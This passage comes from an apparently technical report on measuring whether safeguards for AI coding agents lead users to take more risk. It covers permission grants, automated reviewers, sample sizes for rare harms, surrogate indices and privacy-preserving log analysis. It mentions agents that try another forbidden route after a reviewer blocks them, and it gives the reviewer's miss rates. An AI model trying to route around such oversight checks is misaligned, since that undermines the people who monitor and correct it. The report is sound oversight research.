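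The most serious error arises when a safeguard removes the easy prompts. Suppose a user sees 90 easy prompts, which take 2 seconds each, and 10 hard ones, which take 12 seconds each. The average is 3 seconds. A sandbox then makes the easy prompts unnecessary, and the user, feeling safer, spends only 8 seconds on each hard one. Average review time rises from 3 to 8 seconds, even though the user spends a third less time on every remaining prompt. The median also rises, from 2 to 8. Analysts can avoid this composition effect by comparing prompts of the same kind, such as deletions with other deletions and commands with others of similar length.

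The prompts users see under automated review are especially unusual. Anthropic returns users to manual approval after its reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The prompts that follow come from sessions where something has repeatedly gone wrong or looked dangerous, so their review times are weak evidence of how the same people treat ordinary requests.

### Permission grants

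A permission grant is a standing rule or setting that lets the agent take a class of actions, or access a system, without asking again. The unit of analysis is normally the user. An analyst can measure either the share of active users who make at least one new grant in a given month or the share who have at least one grant in force.

Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. It also found that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow a general-purpose interpreter, such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is almost as broad as allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic does not say whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, but both readings imply that many of the rules are very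 broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority of users" inside OpenAI also allow every command that begins with "python", but they do not give a percentage.

It is better to grade each rule by the most harmful action it permits, or at least to count broad rules separately, because a simple count would treat a Python rule and a rule for one harmless test command as equal.

The share of users with an existing rule can keep rising even when people make new rules less often, because old rules stay in their settings files. Anthropic reported that the share with a hand-made shell rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A five-week before-and-after study of a safeguard would therefore find an increase of about 5 points even if the safeguard had no effect. New grants are the better measure because they change sooner when behaviour changes.

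The tool_decision event uses the label "user_permanent" for new grants that users make at a prompt in an interactive session. It does not record rules that someone types directly into a settings file. Permission for the rest of a session is also hard to identify, because it has the same "user_temporary" label as a single approval. Claude Code versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311 could send another event with a field that distinguished the two, but Anthropic has since dropped that event. An analyst who relied on it would see session grants disappear from the data after the next upgrade.

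Log sampling can also hide grants. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* recommends keeping 10 percent of telemetry for routine monitoring in a team of 50 engineers. A random tenth of the records still gives a fair estimate of the share of actions that users approve, but it will miss most individual grants, so it can't reliably show which users have made one.

Existing rules may also have no effect. Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code when its automated reviewer is on, but it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. While the reviewer is on, a count of rules would therefore overstate what the agent can do without a check.

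Grants also affect the other supervision measures, so one decision can look like three separate changes in behaviour. For example, once a user allows all test commands, those prompts disappear, the auto-approve rate rises, and the remaining prompts are harder on average.

### What developers report about approvals

Logs do not record why someone approved an action, but surveys can help explain it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, respondents weighed an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, where the agent was running and how familiar they were with it. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo the action. About 77 percent of respondents said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. Almost everyone was more willing to grant read-only access.

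The survey also offers some support for the mechanism behind risk compensation. About 82 percent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55 percent said the same when safeguards limited risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment. These are self-reports from volunteers. Relaxing in a sandbox can also be reasonable, since the risk is lower there. It becomes a problem when users extend the same confidence to actions the sandbox does not cover.

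A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure, and that products should not treat them as a stable preference. For the same reasons, a rise in permission grants may not mean that users' trust has risen.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to use records of code review, which most software teams already keep, as a substitute for records of action approval. The study surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 65 of 97 (67 percent) among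 the other developers.

The question covered seven types of action, so "at least one" is an easy threshold to meet. The share of all respondents who often approved a given type without a close look ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet and outside services. The comparison between the two groups is also imprecise. The data are consistent with careful code reviewers having anywhere from less than half the odds of approving actions this way to about 40 percent higher odds. In this sample, most careful code reviewers often approved some actions without a close look. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes, however, were less likely to do so for four of the seven types, including destructive commands.

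Two other results complicate the idea that people take less care because they see less risk. Wu and colleagues found that among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review, but didn't use safeguards more. Both results compare different people at one time, so they can't show how one person would respond to a new safeguard. But they suggest that habits vary a great deal between users, which is a strong reason to compare each user with their own earlier behaviour.

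### The measures side by side

The field names in this table are Claude Code's unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | Numerator and denominator | Unit | Fields needed | What a rise could mean | Main pitfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility mix | Irreversible actions ÷ all attempted actions, or tasks that call for one ÷ all tasks | Action or task | tool_decision with tool details; prompt text and prompt.id for tasks | Riskier delegation, or a more capable agent | Grading errors, a new grading model, extra harmless calls |
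| Auto-approve rate | Actions that run without a person's approval ÷ actions that need approval by default, or the same for sessions | Action or session | decision, source, permission_mode and classifier_verdict; permission_mode_changed; in Codex, codex.tool_decision and the opening settings | More trust, prompt fatigue, harder tasks or a new default | Mechanical change, the broad "config" label, no count of interruptions |
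| Review time per action | Median wait over all prompts that a person answered | Prompt | claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user | Closer reading, harder prompts or time away | Idle time, parallel sessions, loss of the easy prompts |
| Permission grants | Users who make a new standing grant ÷ active users | User | "user_permanent" in tool_decision; settings files for existing rules | More trust, or a wish for fewer prompts | Broad and narrow rules counted alike, old rules piling up, rules that are not in force |

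## Rare severe harms, sample size and stand-in measures

Severe harms are usually too rare to estimate the offset share, which depends on harm, by counting harms with and without the safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing the company's automated reviewer on dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. Anthropic could assemble only 52 such actions.

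### Sample size for a rare harm

Suppose, with invented rates, that a severe harm occurs once in every 100,000 sessions, and a company wants to know whether a safeguard halves that rate. It randomly assigns n sessions to each of two groups. Counts of rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the true rates are μ₀ without the safeguard and μ₁ with it, the estimated difference has a standard error of:

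√((μ₀ + μ₁) ÷ n)

A difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 percent of such studies to pass that threshold (a power of 80 percent), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Setting μ₀ − μ₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

n = 7.85 × (μ₀ + μ₁) ÷ (μ₀ − μ₁)²

*Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* (Cundill and Alexander, 2015) gives the same formula for the two groups combined. With rates of 1 and 0.5 harms per 100,000 sessions, each group needs about 4.7 million sessions. The company would expect about 47 harms in one group and 24 in the other. If its 2,000 developers each ran ten sessions a working day, collecting the data would take almost two years.

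The true requirement is probably higher, because one badly configured project can produce several harms. Cundill and Alexander also give a formula for counts that cluster in this way. Suppose each user runs 100 sessions and, in the group without the safeguard, users who suffer any harm suffer an average of 1.4 harms. If harms cluster similarly in the other group, the study needs about 8.6 million sessions per group. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals raises the number further.

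Detecting a difference in milder harms takes less data. If the rates in the two groups were 1 and 0.5 per 1,000 sessions, 47,000 sessions per group would be enough. For this reason, Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, uses its less severe events to track long-term improvement. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles of driving were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two mildest of its four severity classes.

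### When nobody sees a harm

If each session has probability p of harm, the chance of no harm in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So when an analyst sees no harms in n sessions, the 95 percent upper limit on the harm rate is about 3 ÷ n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

After 300,000 sessions without a harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 100,000 sessions. The company in the example started with that rate, so this record would not show that the safeguard had any effect.

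The limit also holds only if the analyst would have noticed any harm that occurred. If only half of all harms show up in the logs, the limit doubles to 2 in 100,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long.

A team can apply the rule before it collects any data. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* estimates that the study could recruit 1,250 patients treated with the painkiller. The researchers calculated that if none had liver problems, the rate was probably below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected a few cases, so they added a comparison group.

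### Why an offset is harder to detect

An offset is usually a small part of the safeguard's effect, and small differences take far more data to detect. Suppose the safeguard in the example would halve harm if nobody changed their behaviour, but changes in users' behaviour cancel a quarter of that reduction. Harm then falls to 0.625 per 100,000 sessions instead of 0.5, and detecting the offset means distinguishing between those two rates.

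The prediction of 0.5 is also uncertain, because the analyst calculates it by multiplying the rate in the group without the safeguard by the safeguard's miss rate, s. The gap between actual and predicted harm has a standard error of √((μ₁ + s²μ₀) ÷ n). With s at 50 percent, the same steps as before give these sample sizes:

| Offset share | Actual harms per 100,000 sessions | Sessions needed per group |
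|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 3.9 million |
| 50% | 0.75 | 13 million |
| 25% | 0.625 | 44 million |
| 10% | 0.55 | 251 million |

Detecting a 25 percent offset takes about nine times as many sessions as detecting the safeguard's full effect, even when the analyst knows the miss rate exactly. Anthropic's reviewer missed about 9 of 52 real dangerous actions (17 percent), and with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. If users who previously ran the agent without any checks switch to such a reviewer, and harm falls from 1 to 0.3 per 100,000, that range of miss rates means the offset share could be anywhere from 0 to 23 percent, before allowing for chance in the harm counts.

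A study that finds no significant offset may therefore have had little chance of finding one. With 4.7 million sessions per group, a study would miss a true offset share of 25 percent about 85 percent of the time. If it found exactly the predicted harm, its 95 percent confidence interval for the offset share would still run from about −50 to 50 percent, so it would be wrong to report "no risk compensation".

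To show that compensation is small, a team has to choose the largest acceptable increase in advance and then rule out anything larger. The trial protocol *Online-Mediated HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Care and Reduced Monitoring Frequency* does this for men who use a drug that prevents HIV, with unprotected sex acts as the main outcome. The new forms of care will count as no worse only if the researchers can rule out a rate of these acts 1.8 times as high as under the comparison care. That limit is generous, but the study needs only 368 participants for 90 percent power because it counts a common behaviour instead of rare infections.

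### Proxies and how to validate them

A proxy is a frequent, measurable outcome that a study uses in place of a rare harm. If the proxy is irreversible actions, for example, a study needs only about 9,700 independent actions per group to detect a rise from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. Real studies need more because actions by the same user are not independent. The result is useful only if a change in the proxy corresponds to a change in harm.

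| Proxy | Evidence that would validate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility mix | The irreversible actions users add are harmful as often as the earlier ones | Users add only routine emails |
| Auto-approve rate | Similar actions cause more harm when nobody approves them individually | People were approving dangerous actions anyway |
| Review time per action | The same people miss more planted dangerous commands when they answer faster | Experienced users recognise safe commands quickly |
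| Permission grants | Users have more harms after making a broad grant than before it | Users rarely need the access they grant |
| Blocked actions | People who inspect the blocks confirm that most were dangerous | Most blocks are false alarms |
| User undo events | People who inspect the undone actions find that they were harmful | Users undo work they merely dislike |
| Near misses | The ratio of near misses to harms stays stable | The safeguard turns harms into near misses |
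| Severity-graded sessions | Human graders who don't know which group a session came from agree with the model's grades | The sessions chosen for grading are unusual |

Undo events also leave out irreversible actions, which cause many of the most serious harms. If the safeguard is a checkpoint feature, it makes undoing easier, so the number of undo events will rise by design.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. An agent might try to delete a live database, for instance, and fail because its password had expired. Safety managers have long assumed a fixed ratio between near misses and injuries. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care in India, traces this assumption to Heinrich's figure of 300 near misses for every 29 minor injuries and one major injury, and notes that it was "only an estimate". An analyst should measure the ratio for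 each type of agent harm, both before and after the launch.

The best evidence for a proxy comes from past experiments that measured both the proxy and the harm. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, discussed predicting long-term results from short tests. They preferred proxies learned from experiments to ones learned from ordinary usage data, but few platforms had enough long experiments, and validation studies often had too little statistical power to detect a bad proxy.

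Proxies are harder to validate when the harm is rare. For a common outcome, researchers can wait and compare the proxy's predictions with what happened. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predictions from short-term data with actual revenue over 18 months, and after the first month the estimated effects were indistinguishable. Checking a proxy against a harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions takes millions of sessions, and the proxy was meant to avoid the need for that much data. A company can more easily validate proxies against moderately severe harms, but it then has to assume that the same relationship holds for the worst ones.

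### The surrogate index

Several proxies can be combined into one prediction of harm. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to do this with two data sets. The first is an experiment that records the proxies but not the final outcome. The second records the proxies and the outcome, but not who received the treatment. The analyst uses the second data set to predict the outcome from the proxies and earlier characteristics, and this prediction is the surrogate index. The estimated treatment effect is the difference in the average index between the experiment's two groups.

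The method relies on three assumptions. Assignment to the treatment must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for earlier characteristics. The relationship between the proxies and the outcome must be the same in both data sets. The most demanding assumption is surrogacy, that the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxies. Among users with the same proxies and earlier characteristics, knowing who received the treatment must not help predict the outcome. Nobody can test this in the experiment without observing the outcome.

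Athey and colleagues compared a surrogate index with the actual outcome of a job-training programme in California. The index, based on the first six quarters, gave estimates close to the programme's real effect over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller. They propose a "library" of indices that have matched real outcomes in several studies. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) shows how to examine how much a result depends on surrogacy.

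Agent safeguards violate surrogacy by design, because they block harmful actions directly as well as changing what users do. In the earlier worked example, irreversible actions rose from 800 to 1,200 after the launch. An index fitted to the old logs would predict a proportional rise in harms, from 6.4 to 9.6, but harms fell to 2.85. Anthropic's production data show a similar contrast. With its automated reviewer, people no longer approve most actions individually, yet Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 2.4 percent of flagged sessions with the reviewer, compared with 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. However, Anthropic did not assign users at random.

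An analyst can still use the index to predict how many harmful actions reach the safeguard. If the index also captured the poorer human review in the example, it would predict 11.4. The safeguard misses a quarter of these, which gives the 2.85 harms that occurred. The remaining assumption is that the same pattern of behaviour leads to as many harmful actions reaching the safeguard after the launch as it would have before.

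That assumption can fail if something outside the logs affects both the proxy and harm. For example, experienced developers might approve more actions automatically but cause fewer harms because they write clearer requests. An index learned by comparing users would then associate automatic approval with safety, and could predict less harm when a safeguard makes everyone careless. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such hidden causes can produce the surrogate paradox, in which a proxy improves while the real outcome gets worse. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the index for cases with hidden causes.

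The workshop participants considered such reversals rare on online platforms. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95 percent of 200 tests. These comparisons mostly concern engagement and revenue, where the early outcome is usually the same measure as the later one, taken over a shorter period. The participants singled out infrequent, one-off events as a harder case, and severe agent harms are such events.

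### Why blocked actions need a baseline

The logs contain no count of blocked actions from before the launch, because nothing was blocking them then. Blocked actions therefore cannot show whether an agent attempts dangerous actions more often after the launch, even though they seem to measure such attempts directly. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10 percent of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block by Anthropic's automated reviewer. She presents this as evidence that the reviewer has a real effect. The figure cannot show whether people at Gusto began to delegate riskier tasks after they adopted the reviewer.

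Many of those blocks could also be false alarms. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has a 10 percent chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent.

These false alarms can hide a large change in behaviour, as a grading model's false flags can. Suppose 8 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous and the reviewer has the error rates that Anthropic measured. For every 100,000 actions, it blocks about 7 dangerous ones and 400 harmless ones. If users then delegate riskier tasks and the dangerous actions rise to 12, total blocks rise from about 407 to 410. A study would need about 59 million actions in each period to detect that change. If people checked every block and discarded the false alarms, the study would need only about 1.2 million actions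 per period, but people would have to inspect roughly 4,800 blocks in each.

### Running the safeguard silently

A company can create the missing baseline by first running the safeguard silently, so that it evaluates every action and logs its verdict but blocks nothing. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for example, offers a log-only setting for the policies that its agent gateway checks, and recommends it for testing a new guardrail in production.

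Sayer, Buonarosa and colleagues (2010) used a similar design to test a crash-warning system for cars. In *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle Field Operational Test, Methodology and Results Report*, they report that 108 drivers each used a car fitted with the system for 40 days. For the first 12 days the car recorded their driving but gave no warnings. It then gave warnings for 28 days, and the researchers compared each driver's behaviour in the two periods. Every driver had the warnings second, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of growing familiarity with the car.

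In an agent study, the company can avoid that weakness by running the safeguard silently for all users, then turning on blocking for a randomly chosen half. The other half, for whom the safeguard stays silent, serves as the counterfactual, and its logs contain the same kind of verdicts.

The details of the silent period matter:

- The safeguard's version and settings should stay the same throughout, because a stricter version would flag more actions even if users changed nothing.
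- Existing protections, such as permission prompts, should stay on. The company should also decide in advance which verdicts are serious enough to require immediate action.
- Users should not hear about the new safeguard during the silent period, since an announcement alone could make them feel safer.
- The analyst should count at most one flagged action per user request. Once blocking starts, an agent may respond to a block by trying another forbidden route, which adds blocks that could not have occurred in the silent period.

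The period also has to be long enough to measure the outcome of interest. Optimizely's *Configure Execution Guardrails* describes a guardrail that only observes during an agent's first 20 successful runs. That may be enough to learn what the agent normally does, but if none of the 20 runs caused harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 14 percent.

### One primary measure

An analyst who tests several proxies can easily find one that changed by chance. If a safeguard has no effect on behaviour and a study tests four independent measures at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one will appear significant is 19 percent. The study should therefore name one primary measure before the launch and specify its exact definition, the period it covers and the smallest change that would matter.

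The crash-warning trial shows how much this choice can affect the conclusion. With the warnings on, drivers spent 24 percent of their time within one second of the car ahead, up from 21 percent, which suggests more risk-taking. But they also left their lane 7.6 times per 100 miles, down from 14.6, which suggests less. A researcher who chose between these measures after seeing the results could have reported either conclusion.

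For agents, a good primary measure is the share of requested tasks that call for an irreversible action the safeguard does not cover. The seat belt studies similarly looked at deaths among pedestrians, whom seat belts do not protect.

If a study needs several primary measures, it can apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With four measures and an overall threshold of 5 percent, each measure is tested at 1.25 percent, and the study needs about 42 percent more data to keep the same power. The correction is stricter than necessary when the measures are correlated, as auto-approve rates and permission grants often are.

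### Pooling incidents across firms

Firms could reach the required numbers by combining their data. If each firm contributed 100,000 sessions per group, it would take 47 firms to reach 4.7 million. At the rates in the first example, about 17 of them would see no harm in the group without the safeguard. Those firms couldn't calculate the ratio of harm with the safeguard to harm without it from their own data, because that would mean dividing by zero.

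Firms with no harms in that group should stay in the pool anyway. If only firms with at least one took part, the estimated rate there would be about 1.6 per 100,000 instead of 1. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists several methods used in medicine for groups with no events, such as reporting differences in rates instead of ratios, or using the Mantel-Haenszel method, which combines the comparisons within each study. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* proposes adding hypothetical cases to each group that had none, up to a limit of three taken from the rule of three, and checking whether the conclusion changes.

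Firms would also need to agree on what counts as a session and as a severe harm, and to report their total sessions as well as their incidents. The analyst should compare groups within each firm before combining the results. Otherwise, if the firms with the riskiest work also contributed the most sessions with the safeguard, the pooled data could make a useful safeguard look harmful.

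## What privacy-preserving analysis can and cannot show

Companies that sell agents hold logs from far more users than any one customer does, but these logs contain private and commercially sensitive material. Some vendors therefore study them with software that hides individual sessions and shows analysts only summaries and totals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built for this purpose, since renamed Anthropic Insights. The steps that protect users' privacy also remove information that a study of risk compensation needs.

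### How a Clio-type pipeline works

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete inactive customers from a company's live database. A Clio-type system would process the session in six steps:

1. A model reads the session and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out names and other private details. Ordinary code fills in simple facts, such as the number of turns.
2. The system groups sessions with similar descriptions. This one might join others about deleting database records.
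3. It drops every group with too few sessions or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.
6. The analyst sees the groups that are left and their sizes, and can break them down by other recorded facts or over time.

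Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the correct topic from a set of 20 broad topics. A study of risk compensation needs finer distinctions, such as whether the agent deleted records from a live database or a test copy.

The grouping step also complicates before-and-after comparisons. The groups depend on the data, so separate runs for May and June may divide the same tasks differently. Deletions might fall under "manage databases" in May and have their own group in June, even if users asked for the same things.

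### Small groups and rare uses

Suppose the system drops any group with fewer than 100 users. In May, 80 users have the agent delete records from live databases. The vendor launches a sandbox on June 1, and in June 120 users do so. The analyst sees nothing for May and 120 users for June, so the task looks new. If the number had risen from 60 to 90, also a 50 percent increase, the analyst would have seen nothing in either month. Comparing users with and without the sandbox can hide even more, because each group must reach the minimum separately. If 60 of the June users had the sandbox and 60 did not, the system would drop both groups.

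A group this small can still account for most of the harm. If the 80 users in May each cause an expected loss of $500 and 10,000 other users each cause $1, dropping the small group removes 0.8 percent of the users and 80 percent of the expected loss.

Broad categories are less likely to fall below a minimum group size. Anthropic found about 8,000 irreversible actions in its February 2026 study, probably enough to pass any reasonable minimum. But the study's breakdown by task excluded groups with too few distinct actions or too few customers. A risky use by one large customer would be missing from that breakdown, however many people used the customer's product.

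Anthropic doesn't apply the minimums when it uses Clio to enforce its own rules. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a small number of authorised staff can see these results and trace them to individual accounts. In October 2024, Anthropic launched computer use, which lets Claude operate a desktop, and then used Clio to look for unexpected harms. A vendor's safety team may therefore be able to study rare uses that outside researchers can't see, if the vendor's privacy policies allow it.

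### Users and customers missing from the data

Comparing users with their own earlier behaviour requires linked records. Anthropic can link a user's requests across sessions in Claude Code, but not reliably on its public API. If irreversible actions on the API rose after a launch, an analyst could not tell whether existing users had become bolder or new users had arrived.

Losing the links also reduces precision when the same people use the product in both months. People who delegate risky work in May are likely to do so in June, and a linked comparison removes these stable differences between users. If the correlation between users' behaviour in the two months is 0.7, an analyst without links would have to report a standard error about 1.8 times as large as an analyst with them.

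Privacy settings can remove all of a customer's data from an analysis. The results in the Clio paper exclude Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers, as well as any customer with a zero-retention agreement, which stops Anthropic from keeping their data. If a product collects data only from people who opt in, the data omits everyone else, who may behave differently.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of users work for companies with zero-retention agreements. After a safeguard launches, the share of their tasks that is irreversible rises from 2 to 4 percent, while everyone else's stays at 0.5 percent. If all users delegate the same number of tasks, the overall share rises from 0.95 to 1.55 percent. The vendor finds no change because it has data only on the other 70 percent of users. Collecting more data from those users would make its estimate more precise but would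 not correct the error.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions but excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Non-interactive sessions usually have no one present to stop a mistake.

### Labels that analysts cannot check

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies, each using roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. The researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, so they could not tell whether total use had grown. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

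The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. An agent study could use SWE-chat, a public set of coding-agent sessions, which would be a closer match.

Results also depend heavily on the definition and on whether the model labels whole conversations or single actions. One of the three groups, a Stanford laboratory, found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of conversations, counting any work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Anthropic's 0.8 percent is the share of single API actions that are irreversible. The two results are compatible, but an analyst who used one as the baseline for the other would wrongly infer an enormous change.

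Summaries can omit important actions. When Anthropic's staff checked 200 conversations by hand, 96 percent of the summaries were accurate, and most of the errors came from long conversations in which the summary omitted some of the user's requests. Agent sessions are often long, so asking the model directly whether a session contains an irreversible action is safer than looking for one in a general summary.

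Analysts can partly check labels against telemetry without reading any text. In the study of 400,000 sessions, the logs recorded code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code. This figure gives little indication of how many coding sessions the model missed, so analysts should also check how many of the sessions with logged code changes received that label.

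### Attacks on Clio-type systems

Vendors have good reason not to relax these protections for researchers. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. They mixed synthetic medical conversations with real ones from WildChat and tried to recover each patient's disease from the published summaries. Their attacker could add conversations to the data and knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom.

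When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker could confidently name the disease in 17 percent of cases and was right every time. With another company's models, the attacker named a disease in 65 percent of cases and was almost always right. The attack was much less effective on larger data sets. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it succeeded against 2 percent of patients when the copy used Claude models. In a separate test, the automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease.

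Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. Imperial College London audited the data Anthropic shared in its pilot and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an outsider who can both see the summaries and add conversations. If vendors respond by raising their minimums or restricting access further, rare uses will become even harder to study.

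### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on filters. It limits how much one person's data can affect what an analysis releases. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only by one person's records, and any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in E]

A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including one person's data can make a result at most about 11 percent more likely. At ε = 1 the limit is a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is very little protection.

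Before releasing a count, an analyst can add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × k ÷ ε, where k is the most that one person can add to the count.

In the earlier example, the count of irreversible actions rises from 80 to 120. If the analyst counts at most one action per user each month and releases each count with ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 on each count and 20 on their difference. If behaviour did not change, noise alone would produce a difference of 40 or more, in either direction, about 5.5 percent of the time.

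The counts also vary by chance. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the rise of 40 is 2.8 standard errors from zero without the privacy noise and 1.6 with it, so a rise that would have been clearly significant no longer is.

Counting one action per user also hides some of the change, because someone who goes from one deletion a month to ten counts once in both months. The analyst could count up to 20 actions per user, but this makes the noise 20 times as large:

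| ε for each count | Most actions counted per user | Noise on each count (standard deviation) | Noise on the difference (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 283 | 400 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 20 | 28 | 40 |

If the users in the example averaged three irreversible actions a month, the count would rise from 240 to 360. With ε = 0.1, noise of 400 would obscure that increase.

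The noise doesn't grow with the number of users, so it matters much less for common behaviour. If the product had 100 times as many users and the count rose from 8,000 to 12,000, noise of 20 would hardly obscure the increase.

Every extra release about the same people weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. The two monthly counts together have an ε of 0.2. To keep the total at 0.1, the analyst would have to release each count with an ε of 0.05, which doubles the noise on the difference to 40. The values of ε do not add up when the counts cover separate groups of people, so comparing users with and without a safeguard in the same month uses less of the privacy allowance than comparing the same users before and after they get it.

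In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied differential privacy to a Clio-type system at Google. Their loosest setting preserved 72 percent of the topics found by a version without formal privacy protection, and their strictest preserved 8 percent. Even at the strictest setting, the values of ε added up to about 5, far above the 0.1 in the example. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, and Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared. Their guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for people who have many conversations.

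### Ways to recover the comparison

A vendor can attach each user's rollout group to every record, but must do so before the system aggregates the records, because nobody can divide the finished totals by rollout group. Clio can already break down results by other recorded facts, and rollout group would be one more. Splitting the results by rollout group also leaves fewer users in each category, so more categories may fall below the minimum.

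The system can also calculate the change and release only that number. In the worked example, each user can alter the change between May and June by at most one. Releasing the change with ε = 0.1 adds noise of 14, compared with 40 for releasing two counts with the same total ε. But the analyst would learn only that the count rose by roughly 40, not whether it started at 80 or 8,000.

Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions did more complex analysis inside a private system, using regressions that compared similar kinds of work and accounted for repeated sessions by the same user. Outsiders would still depend on the vendor to run the analysis and approve its release. Anthropic found its pilot slow and resource-intensive, and it altered or removed some categories that described how people got around its safeguards against misuse. These changes affected less than 5 percent of categories and conversations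 in each study, but a study of how users work around an agent's safeguards could lose some of its most relevant results.

Fixing the categories before launch keeps the May and June data comparable. A vendor could use a few broad categories, such as "irreversible and outside the sandbox", so that each has at least the minimum number of users. But fixed categories can miss new kinds of risky use, which Clio's open-ended grouping was designed to find.

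Researchers could instead recruit a panel of users who agree to have their sessions read and linked. Researchers could then check labels against the text and follow each person through the launch. Volunteers may be unusually careful, though, especially when they know someone is watching. Panels are also too small to study the rarest uses. If 1 user in 10,000 deletes records from live databases, a panel of 2,000 has an 82 percent chance of including none of them.

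Enterprise customers can study their own logs without going through the vendor's system. They can link actions to users, inspect the commands and include work that the vendor doesn't keep under zero-retention agreements. But one company may have too few users to detect a change, and its employees may object to having their prompts read. Pooling totals from several companies would help, though very small totals could still identify someone.

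## Staged rollouts and difference-in-differences

In a staged rollout, a company releases a safeguard to different groups of users at different times. Users still waiting for the safeguard can show what would have happened to the others without it. This comparison is most reliable when the release order is random. If it isn't, an analyst can still estimate the effect with difference-in-differences, but has to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard.

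### Running a randomised rollout

The company first chooses whether to randomise sessions, users or teams. Randomising sessions is usually a poor choice, because someone who relaxes in a sandboxed session may stay relaxed in a later session without a sandbox. Assigning each user to a single group avoids this. Assigning whole teams also limits the influence between colleagues in different groups, but the study then needs more users.

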